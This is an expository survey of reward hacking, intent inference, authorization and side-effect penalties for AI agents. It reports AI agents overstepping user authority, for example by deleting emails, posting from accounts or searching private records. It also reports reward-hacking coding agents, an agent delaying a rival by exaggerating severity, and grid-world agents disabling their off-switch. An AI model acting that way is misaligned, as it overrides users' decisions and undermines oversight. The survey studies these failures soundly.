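Designers rarely have a reward function that captures everything they want, so they use a *proxy*. When an agent does well on the proxy but badly on the true objective, researchers call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. A well-known case is a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, consider both terms unfair to the agent because it correctly optimized a flawed score.

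In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when a proxy is certain to be safe. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ would raise the score on the proxy but lower it on the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it ignores the kitchen, it never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic, worth 1 point to the owner, above a clean bedroom and kitchen, worth 2.

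This reassuring result for the first proxy depends on the robot having few options. To see why, suppose that in the disk example the correct penalty for a lost file is 50, but the designer sets it at 25.

| Policy | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Back up first | 5.75 | 5.5 |
| Delete at once | 5 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin between backing up and doing nothing | 2.88 | 2.75 |

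Among the first three policies, the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Once the agent can flip a coin, this no longer holds, because going from the coin flip to deleting at once raises the proxy score from 2.88 to 5 but lowers the true score from 2.75 to 0.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens almost always. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered. But a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite list of policies that lead to different behavior. They concluded that a reward for a narrow task can't be guaranteed safe when judged by people's broader values. They recommended using learned rewards only to train a policy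 in a controlled setting, and testing that policy before deploying it.

The definition is very strict, as they acknowledge, and a proxy that counts as hackable may never be hacked. In the table, an agent that finds the best policy under the proxy will back up first, which is what the user wants. But learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy, and someone who watched an agent go from the coin flip to deleting at once would see its score nearly double.

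*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some existing policy, and optimizing it counts as hacking only if the true reward ends up lower than under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition. Ignoring the correlation requirement, suppose the existing policy is the coin flip, with a true score of 2.75. Optimizing the proxy with a penalty of 25 isn't hacking, because its best policy has a true score of 5.5. Optimizing a proxy with no penalty is hacking, because its best policy is to delete at once, which has a true score of 0.

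### What happens to the features left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled a person who cares about several attributes of the world, all competing for limited resources, and a robot whose proxy objective includes only some of them. They proved that if the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because the robot can still improve its score as long as lowering an omitted attribute frees resources for an included one.

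In one of their examples, a company's recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The company optimizes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Shifting resources toward revenue and engagement raises the total at first, to a maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at 0, assuming they can't go lower. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

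The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The gain from raising any attribute further must eventually be worth less than what is given up for it, and an attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. If both hold, any fixed proxy that leaves something out will eventually push the person's welfare below any given level.

The theorem also assumes that the robot always gains from having more of what it is optimizing. This assumption fits some objectives better than others. An agent that earns a point for every free gigabyte ends up emptying the disk, while an agent told to get disk usage below 90% can stop there. A threshold limits the damage, although the softbot deleted irreplaceable files before reaching it.

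Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two remedies in the model. The robot can keep the unmentioned attributes as they are, or people can revise the proxy as conditions change. Combining the two leads to the best possible outcome. Revision alone works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. In the recommendation example, someone would have to notice when the four attributes were level.

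### The crash rates that published rewards would tolerate

Knox and colleagues examined how well researchers write rewards in practice. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied 10 of them closely, often writing to the authors for missing details. One of the eight checks they developed looks for rewards that encourage a style of driving instead of measuring results, and 13 of the 19 papers had them. One such reward penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

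Another check compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the 10 reward functions allowed this comparison, and seven of the nine, including one for a racing video game, gave the crash a higher score. The reward function in the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point for each meter of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for maximum collision damage. Knox and colleagues estimated that crashing halfway through a one-kilometer trip earned 501 points, while staying parked earned 0.

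The other two reward functions preferred the parked car, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk they would accept. Let *G* be the total reward for a trip and *p* the share of trips that succeed. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

*G*(parked) = *p* · *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) · *G*(crash)

One of the two was for crossing an intersection. It gave −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing is about 20 meters long and takes 4 seconds, and that a parked car waits out the 20-second time limit:

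- Success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- Crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- Parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

This gives *p* = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835, which is roughly five successful crossings for every crash. Counting the half crossing before the crash, the car covers about 110 meters per collision. Under this reward, driving is better than staying parked if the car crashes less often than that.

The strictest of the nine rewards allowed about one crash per kilometer. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. The figures depend on their assumptions about distances and speeds, and all the systems drove in simulators. But the gap is so large that better estimates would hardly change the conclusion.

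A possible defense is that a heavy penalty teaches an untrained agent not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty during training and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. None of the papers seems to have separated the true reward from such training aids. All eight research groups that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This method can hide a flaw, because a reward that works with one learning algorithm and a short training run may fail with a better algorithm or a longer run.

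### Does it help that language models understand?

Users of AI agents based on language models usually state the objective in words. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent's specification as a set of goals, constraints and budgets for resources such as time or money. One could reply to the arguments above that these models already know what people ordinarily want, so users don't need to assign points to a thesis if the agent knows that students value their theses.

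This is a good reply to worries about literal-minded agents like the softbot, and it removes much of the work of spelling out an instruction. But the theorems concern what raises the agent's score, so they apply even to an agent that understands what the user wants. If developers train a coding agent by rewarding it when the tests pass, the tests are a proxy, and an agent that knows what the user wanted still earns the reward for code that merely passes. Qi and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning algorithms are prone to this kind of exploitation.

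Agents also don't reliably act on what they understand. Some of the models that took over a drifting stock portfolio could state the correct goal but still kept the wrong stocks. When Claude Mythos 5 saw stronger signs that its target was real, it mentioned that possibility far more often but was hardly less likely to go ahead. Reminding it at the right time which systems it was allowed to access worked much better, so stating a limit can help even when understanding alone does not.

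## Working out what the person meant and allowed

An agent that gets its objective in words has to infer much of what the user meant. Told to "clear out the old files", it has to work out what counts as old, whether shared folders are included, and whether the user would mind losing the only copy of something. The user can add rules, but the agent will have to interpret those too, and apply them to cases the user never considered.

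### Why more rules don't settle it

In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. They call this the interpretation problem. Suppose the user tells the agent "never delete anything important" and explains that a file is important if it was opened in the past year. A virus scanner opens every file each night, so every file is important. If the scanner doesn't count, a wedding video that nobody has watched for two years is unimportant. Another rule could fix this case, but the agent would have to interpret that rule too.

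Badea and Artus's best example is the "flying wedge" in American football. Players invented this formation, in which the whole team linked arms in a V around the ball carrier and charged. No rule prohibited it, but the sport outlawed it because it was dangerous and dull to watch and left little room for skill, although the rules had never mentioned skill. Badea and Artus conclude that the values that guide how people read rules lie outside the rules, and that people sometimes notice a value only when something threatens it. This is a problem for anyone writing a specification, because they can't list values they haven't noticed.

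They add that the danger grows with an agent's power to affect the world. A chess program that interprets its goal in an unwelcome way can only make strange moves, while an agent with full access to a disk can erase it. They also distinguish errors about goals and limits from errors about facts. The softbot that deleted irreplaceable files made an error about limits, while the coding agent that mistook directory junctions for ordinary folders had its facts wrong.

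As a remedy, Badea and Artus propose giving agents values instead of more rules, teaching those values by example and correction, and measuring success partly by how people respond, for instance by whether they trust the agent. But "being trusted" is also open to interpretation, since an agent could earn trust by hiding its errors. They accept that the problem can be reduced but not removed.

The argument is also weaker than it sounds, because a rule may allow endless readings without all of them being equally plausible. Most people, for example, can follow the rule "keep off the grass". An agent could therefore treat the possible readings as hypotheses and use evidence to decide between them. Inverse reward design and assistance games both formalize this idea.

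### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a designer who tests a robot in some environments and writes a reward that works well there. Later the robot meets something new. Instead of taking the written reward as the definition of what the designer wants, the robot reasons as follows:

1. It lists possible true rewards and gives each a starting probability.
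2. For each one, it works out how well the behavior produced by the *written* reward would have scored in the *test* environments.
3. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that score well there, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities.
4. In the new environment, it picks a plan that does acceptably under all the true rewards that remain plausible.

The assumption in step 3 is

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behavior in the test environment)

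where β says how good the designer is at writing rewards.

In the disk example, suppose the designer wrote a reward with no penalty for lost files, and the agent thinks the true penalty per lost file is equally likely to be 0 or 50. If every file on the test disks had a copy, the agent would have deleted at once and scored 10 with or without a penalty. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence either way, so the agent's probability that the designer cares about lost files stays at 50%.

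Suppose the test disks did hold irreplaceable files, with the usual 0.2 chance of losing one. The resulting behavior would have been worth 0 to a designer who cared if the penalty was left out, and 5.5 if the penalty was 50. With β = 1 and only these two rewards to choose from, a designer who cared would leave the penalty out about 0.4% of the time, and a designer who didn't care would leave it out about 98% of the time. If the penalty is missing, the probability that the designer cares therefore drops to about 0.4%. So an omission is informative only about situations the designer had in mind.

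The agent's choice also depends on how it uses these probabilities. Averaging over the possible rewards is the same as planning with the average penalty. If the agent gives the penalty of 50 a probability of 30%, the average penalty is 15. Deleting at once then looks better than backing up, because it is worth 7 on average and backing up is worth 5.85. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst plausible reward. In the worst case, deleting is worth 0 and backing up is worth 5.5, so the agent makes the backup.

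Inverse reward design was tested on a grid where the designer had thought of grass, dirt and a target, but not lava. A robot often drove through the lava if it took the reward literally, but mostly avoided it if it used inverse reward design, even with only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when a classifier had first labeled every square as grass, dirt or target. The classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The robot using inverse reward design considered only rewards that were simple sums of the raw sensor readings, and these fitted behavior planned from the labels less well.

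A robot that plans for the worst case avoids lava because it is unfamiliar, but it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. The method also fails if the true reward isn't among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that the robot use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

### A shared reward that only the person knows

In an *assistance game*, the person keeps giving the robot evidence of what they want by acting alongside it, rather than giving evidence once in a written reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game as a Markov decision process with two players, the person and the robot. Both affect the state *s* and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where *a*ᴴ is the person's action and *a*ᴿ the robot's. The parameter θ describes what the person wants.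 The person knows θ, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

The robot doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee for itself. Its uncertainty about θ can also give it a reason to let the person switch it off, an idea known as the off-switch game.

Earlier methods assumed that the person acts as an expert who ignores the robot. One of the paper's examples shows why this is a poor way to teach. A person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples:

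| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

An expert acting as if alone would make two staples, but the robot would then wrongly infer that staples matter much more than paperclips. Making one of each loses 0.02 in immediate reward but gains about 4 overall because it gives the robot a better signal. In the best joint strategy, the person does this whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach rather than just perform the task.

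Finding the best joint strategy is hard because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a performance guarantee for repeated games of this kind. Over many rounds, the person and robot earn on average at least about 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, a relative of P = NP that few complexity theorists believe. The guarantee requires the person to follow a particular learning algorithm too, which real users won't do.

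### When the model of the person is wrong

Both methods depend on a model of how people choose. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they noticed only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheap pack, which contains more peanuts, concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman and colleagues found that, in the worst cases, a wrong guess about the available options can teach the robot the opposite of the truth, while other wrong guesses made no difference on average.

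Mistaking short-sightedness for a preference has a similar effect. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead heads for a nearby reward without seeing a better one farther off. A robot that assumes near-rational behavior infers that the distant reward can't be much better. Robots can also misread people who are still learning what they like. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), help from a robot that ignored this learning was worse than no help in almost every case.

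A robot can even become impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, have a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. For the shape the person wants, the only good next move is to put a block at the side. For the other shape, a block at the side or on top would be equally good. If the robot assumes that the person is working alone, and its initial belief in the correct shape is *b*, then after seeing a block at the side its belief rises to at most

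2*b* / (1 + *b*)

This raises the robot's probability for the right shape from 30% to 46%, so it still builds the wrong one. If the robot starts with a probability above two-thirds for the wrong shape, nothing the person does with the next block will make it switch to the right one.

The robot can solve this by reading the person's moves as signals. Someone who wanted the other shape could have made that clear by putting a block on top, so a block at the side points to the shape that requires it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a limited class of games, one move is then enough to identify the goal. But an older experiment with real people's demonstrations, *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), gives some reason for caution. A robot that read actions as deliberate teaching guessed the goal no better than a literal one, even when the people were trying to teach, and mistaking ordinary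 behavior for teaching did more harm than the reverse mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that reading moves as signals makes the robot more responsive and gives the person more control, whether or not the model is accurate. That seems right for the blocks, where the person could not correct the literal robot at all.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in a robot's model of a person can in principle lead to an enormous error in the reward it infers. Their proof relies on a person whose behavior is odd at exactly the points the robot happens to observe. They also proved that if people's choices vary smoothly and consistently with what they want, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Simulations and data from real players of a simple video game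 fitted this more hopeful result. Improving a model of the user is therefore probably worthwhile, even though it will never be perfect.

### When a question is worth asking

Sometimes the agent can ask the person, and whether it should depends on how much the answer would improve its choice. In the disk example, deleting at once is worth 10, backing up first is worth 6, and losing a file subtracts 50. Suppose the 0.2 chance of a loss is the chance that the disk holds an irreplaceable file, which deleting at once would certainly destroy, and that a backup fails 5% of the time.

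| | No irreplaceable file (80%) | Irreplaceable file (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 10 | 10 − 50 = −40 | 0 |
| Back up first | 6 | 6 − 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Ask, then choose | 10 (delete) | 3.5 (back up) | 8.7 |

Without asking, the agent can achieve an expected value of at most 5.5. If it asks and learns whether there is an irreplaceable file, the expected value rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 8.7. Asking is worthwhile if the user's time and the delay together reduce the value by less than the difference, 3.2.

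A question is useful when its answer could change what the agent does, so its value depends on how uncertain the agent is. If the chance of an irreplaceable file is only 1%, the question is worth about 0.44, because the agent would delete at once anyway and would nearly always be right. At 90% it is worth 0.4, because the agent would make a backup anyway. It is worth most, about 3.7, when the chance is around 8% and neither deleting nor backing up is clearly better.

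### What the person has allowed

An agent may know exactly what a user wants and still lack permission to do it. For example, a user may want a tidy inbox but ask only for suggestions, so that they can make the final decisions themselves. A user may also permit more than they want, such as by authorizing an agent to spend up to $500 on a flight while hoping it will spend $200.

Lawyers have long dealt with this distinction. In agency law, a *principal* appoints an *agent* to act on their behalf. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain that the agent's actual authority covers both what the principal expressly said and what the agent "reasonably understands" the principal to have allowed. In their example, an assistant has to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss gives no other instructions and picks up the phone.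 The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think this was probably within the assistant's authority, given the urgency and the lack of guidance.

The law therefore relies on a standard from outside the instruction, what a reasonable person in the same position would have believed, rather than on instructions that need no interpretation. This is close to what Badea and Artus would predict, but courts apply the standard only afterward, too late to stop a deletion.

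Other parts of agency law fit software badly. Desai and Riedl point out that software, unlike a human agent, doesn't agree to the arrangement and has no reason to fear being fired, sued or made to pay. But developers can require software to keep its principal informed, and it has much less freedom than an employee to disobey. Desai and Riedl propose limiting what an agent can do at the interfaces that connect it to other services, and training agents to follow duties such as loyalty.

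### How often agents overstep

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within what the user allowed, whereas most safety tests for agents look for harm. In its example, Emily asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list but has already deleted a few promotional emails. She loses nothing of value, but the agent has made a decision that she had kept for herself. Summer Yue lost control in the same way when her agent began trashing her emails after she had told it to wait.

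Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, came out in October 2026. The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority and developed them into 286 tasks. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user did not authorize. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but does not authorize it to post there from the user's account. The test environment never blocks unauthorized actions, but the agent can always complete the task without them. A simulated user answers the agent's questions.

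Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three *harnesses* (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. The rate was almost the same, 19.1%, among runs that completed the task. It also varied with the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol took an unauthorized action in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

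| Comparison | Unauthorized action | Unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
| Direct harm from overstepping (91 matched pairs of tasks) | Yes: 17.9% | No: 20.8% |
| Source of pressure (87 matched pairs) | Malicious: 17.6% | Benign: 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | Yes: 14.0% | No: 21.6% |

The difference between the harmful and harmless versions could be due to chance, but the difference between malicious and benign pressure is unlikely to be (p = 0.002). Malicious pressure means text planted in the agent's surroundings that tells it to do something unauthorized or misrepresents what it may do. Benign pressure covers ordinary features of the instruction or the work. One possible explanation is that developers have trained models to resist planted commands, and everyday pressure doesn't look like an attack.

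The result about consulting the user is a correlation. It held after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but they didn't randomly assign agents to ask or not. Agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see. The simulated user also refused every unauthorized proposal, so an agent that asked the right question got an unusually dependable answer.

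Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. This claim is too strong, because they built the tasks from cases where agents had already overstepped. For these tasks, though, the figure may be too low, because the benchmark counts only the unauthorized actions on its list. A language model scored the runs, but a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on authorization in 97.

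*Authorization drift* means that an agent goes further and further beyond what it was allowed to do during a task, with no attacker involved. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) introduces 648 tasks with a tempting shortcut. In one example, an agent has to draft a follow-up email using a contact record it already has, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The models that completed the most tasks took unauthorized actions in 43% to 61% of runs. Some weaker models overstepped much less, but often because they did little at all. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, overstepped in 3% of runs and completed the task in only 27%.

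At least one model completed 86% of the analyzed tasks without overstepping, so the shortcuts were usually avoidable. But when the researchers checked 20 tasks by hand, they judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. They describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Newer models have replaced the strongest ones they tested.

Another November study suggests that newer models may behave better. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) had two agents prepare separate software releases on a shared system that let either agent cancel the other's jobs. No agent did so when the prompt didn't list cancelling as an option, even though the tool was available. When the prompt listed it, stated the payoff and rewarded agents for beating each other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. So the way an interface presents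 an action can matter as much as whether the action is permitted. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never took the same kind of opportunity in 100 runs.

Kanchi also found that keeping agents to their assignments doesn't prevent all harm. In a second setting, each agent handled one security incident, and the more severe incident got help first. An agent forbidden to touch its rival's incident could still delay the rival by exaggerating the severity of its own.

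### The cost of too many questions

An agent that asked about everything would rarely overstep, but it would save its user little work. *Position* (2026), a paper on assistive agents and accessibility, describes how an agent may err either way, by booking a ride to an unverified location without confirming it or by asking needless questions when little is at stake. In AuthorizationBench, Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user before finishing in 45.6% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 8.3%.

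Many users already find that supervising an agent takes too much effort. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent doing delegated work in a way its user didn't expect. One user wrote that checking most of the agent's actions made a job take several times longer than doing it alone. The posts can't show how common such failures are, since people tend to post about unusual or annoying experiences.

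Mittal and colleagues then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users. The users thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice. Relying on people to catch errors by watching is therefore least dependable for the most severe failures, which is a reason for the agent to raise important decisions itself.

Frequent questions can also make the answers worse. Suppose the disk agent asks whether there is an irreplaceable file and acts on the answer, but a user tired of questions wrongly says "no" in a share *m* of the cases where there is one. The expected value of asking falls from 8.7 to

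8.7 × (1 − *m*)

Asking is still worth 7.83 if the user misses one such file in ten. If the user misses more than about 37% of them, asking is worse than quietly making a backup, even if asking carries no penalty. If the user always says "no" without looking, asking is worth 0, the same as deleting at once.

An agent can interrupt the user less by combining related decisions into one question and asking only when the answer could change what it does. It can also make errors less harmful. If moving files to a recycle bin reduces the loss from a wrong deletion from 50 to 5, the question about irreplaceable files has an expected value of only 0.15, and the agent can usually go ahead without asking.

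## Ruling out harm and side effects

An agent can't ask its user about everything it might damage, and the user can't list it all in advance. Researchers have therefore looked for general ways to make an agent leave things alone. Some write limits for the planner, some penalize the agent for changing the world, and others try to define harm. Nearly all of these methods compare the agent's effects with an alternative course of events, and the right alternative is hard to choose.

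### Two limits on a plan

Weld and Etzioni proposed two constraints for the softbot. Both use a condition *C* that applies to every file, such as "file *f* is on tape or still exists on the disk".

- *dont-disturb*(*C*): if *C* is true at the start, it must stay true after every step of the plan.
- *restore*(*C*): if *C* is true at the start, it must be true again when the plan ends, unless the goal itself requires it to be false.

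The first constraint takes priority over the user's order, and the order takes priority over the second constraint. If the softbot can free space only by deleting valuable files that have no backup, it should refuse. If it uncompresses old mail to search it, it should compress the mail again afterward, unless that would prevent it from doing what the user asked.

Both constraints forbid only new violations. An agent that must not make private files readable doesn't have to fix one that was already readable. As a result, *dont-disturb* constraints can never contradict each other. The tape condition also closes the loophole in the earlier backup rule. The condition applies to the file, not the act of deleting, so the agent can't delete the original and then wipe the tape.

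The planner compares the effects of each action it considers with each constraint. Suppose it considers deleting paper.tex, which is not on tape. It has four possible responses:

1. *Disavow*: accept the action because its bad effect was already true at the start. This doesn't apply, since paper.tex still exists.
2. *Confront*: if the bad effect happens only under some condition, make that condition false first. This doesn't apply either, because the command deletes the file in all conditions.
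3. *Evade*: keep the constraint true in another way, here by copying paper.tex to tape.
4. *Refuse*: drop the action and look for another way to free space.

The check is fast because its running time grows only with the number of effects and the length of the constraint. Restoration is less reliable because the planner adds cleanup steps only after finding a plan that reaches the goal. It may therefore pick an action with side effects that can't be undone when another action would have avoided them. Weld and Etzioni expected this to be rare, since most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible.

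The method needs complete knowledge, a predictable world that nothing else changes, and a description of each action that lists everything the action changes. If the description of the coding agent's script had mentioned only the old copy of the project, the script would have passed the check and still deleted the live files. The constraint also doesn't protect new files that the user saves while the softbot is working, because they didn't exist at the start.

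### Penalties for side effects

Someone still has to decide what the agent must not disturb. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a penalty that would make such a list unnecessary. An agent crossing a room should take a slightly longer path to avoid breaking a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

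task reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state)

Here *d* measures how far the current state is from a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

One way to measure *d* is by how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Let R(*x*; *y*) be 1 if the agent is already in state *y*, 0 if it can never get there from *x*, and something in between if it needs several steps. The penalty is then 1 − R(current; baseline). But this reaches its maximum after one irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* solves this by averaging the loss over all states *s* in the set *S*:

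*d* = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max( R(baseline; *s*) − R(current; *s*), 0 )

For example, suppose a disk holds two irreplaceable files, so there are four possible states: both files exist, only the first, only the second, or neither. Ignoring the number of steps, all four are reachable at the start. Deleting one file makes two of them unreachable, which gives a penalty of 0.5. Deleting both makes three unreachable and raises the penalty to 0.75.

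Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked at the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Breaking expensive factory equipment makes many goals harder, probably including the one the designers will wish they had specified. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses a set of extra reward functions. Let Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most the agent could earn under the *i*th extra reward function after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ be doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

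R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)

In the disk example, suppose there is no penalty for lost files and doing nothing has a value of 0. Suppose also that, after the division in the formula, deleting shifts the agent's ability to reach other goals by 1 and backing up shifts it by 0.1.

| Penalty weight λ | Delete at once (10 − λ) | Back up first (6 − 0.1λ) | Do nothing | Best option |
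|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5.8 | 0 | Delete at once |
| 20 | −10 | 4 | 0 | Back up first |
| 80 | −70 | −2 | 0 | Do nothing |

At weights below about 4.4 the agent still deletes immediately, and above 60 it does nothing. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering the weight gradually until the agent does something useful. That works here because the first useful thing the agent does is make a backup. But if backing up changed the agent's abilities by more than 0.6, no weight would make it the best option. This could happen because the penalty also counts intended changes, and freeing space affects many other goals with or without a backup.

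### Choosing the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were when it began | It prevents changes made by others |
| Inaction | How things would be if it had never acted | It undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | How things would be if it had skipped its latest action | It misses delayed effects unless it simulates what happens next |

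In one test, set in a small grid world, a conveyor belt carried sushi toward a hungry customer. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt so that nobody could eat it. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. With the inaction baseline, most versions collected the reward and then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have if they had done nothing. With the stepwise baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility avoided both problems, and they also avoided pushing a box into a corner where nobody could get it out.

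Turner and colleagues ran a similar set of five tests. Their full method passed all five, while an ordinary learning agent passed two. The method used random extra reward functions, and as few as five were enough. This supports the idea that very different goals depend on many of the same things.

In one of the five tests, the agent could disable its own off-switch. Agents penalized only for losing abilities disabled it, because staying on let them achieve more. Penalizing gains as well as losses prevented this, but only for agents that planned ahead with a perfect model of the grid. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also discourage desirable changes.

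Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible for a real disk. Attainable utility is easier to compute, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that it scales to complex environments.

Choosing the baseline is a harder problem, because doing nothing isn't always harmless. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. Compared with that crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as harmless, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but someone has to work out the equivalent for every task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related idea from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, which is to compare an agent's performance with that of an agent that always leaves the decision to a person.

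### Protecting other people's goals

An agent can keep its own options open while closing off someone else's. On a shared computer, it might delete a dataset that it can download again but a colleague can't.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the agent extra reward for staying able to do a randomly drawn possible future task. A baseline policy filters out bad outcomes that would have happened anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere with them. The method protects other people only if the possible tasks include theirs and those people can do what the agent can.

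A planner could instead check directly how its plan would affect other people's goals. For each goal the colleague might have later, the planner would check whether the colleague could still achieve it, with their own permissions, once the plan is finished. If two plans free the same amount of space and only one removes the dataset, the planner would choose the one that keeps it.

The planner then needs to know what other people might want. Weld and Etzioni considered having an agent tidy up after everyone, but an agent that doesn't know what others are trying to do might put things away while someone is still using them. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) estimates what others want by projecting the agent's own rewards onto them. This is reasonable when both need to avoid the same harm, such as a collision, but less so when the harm doesn't affect the agent, such as the loss of someone's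 wedding video.

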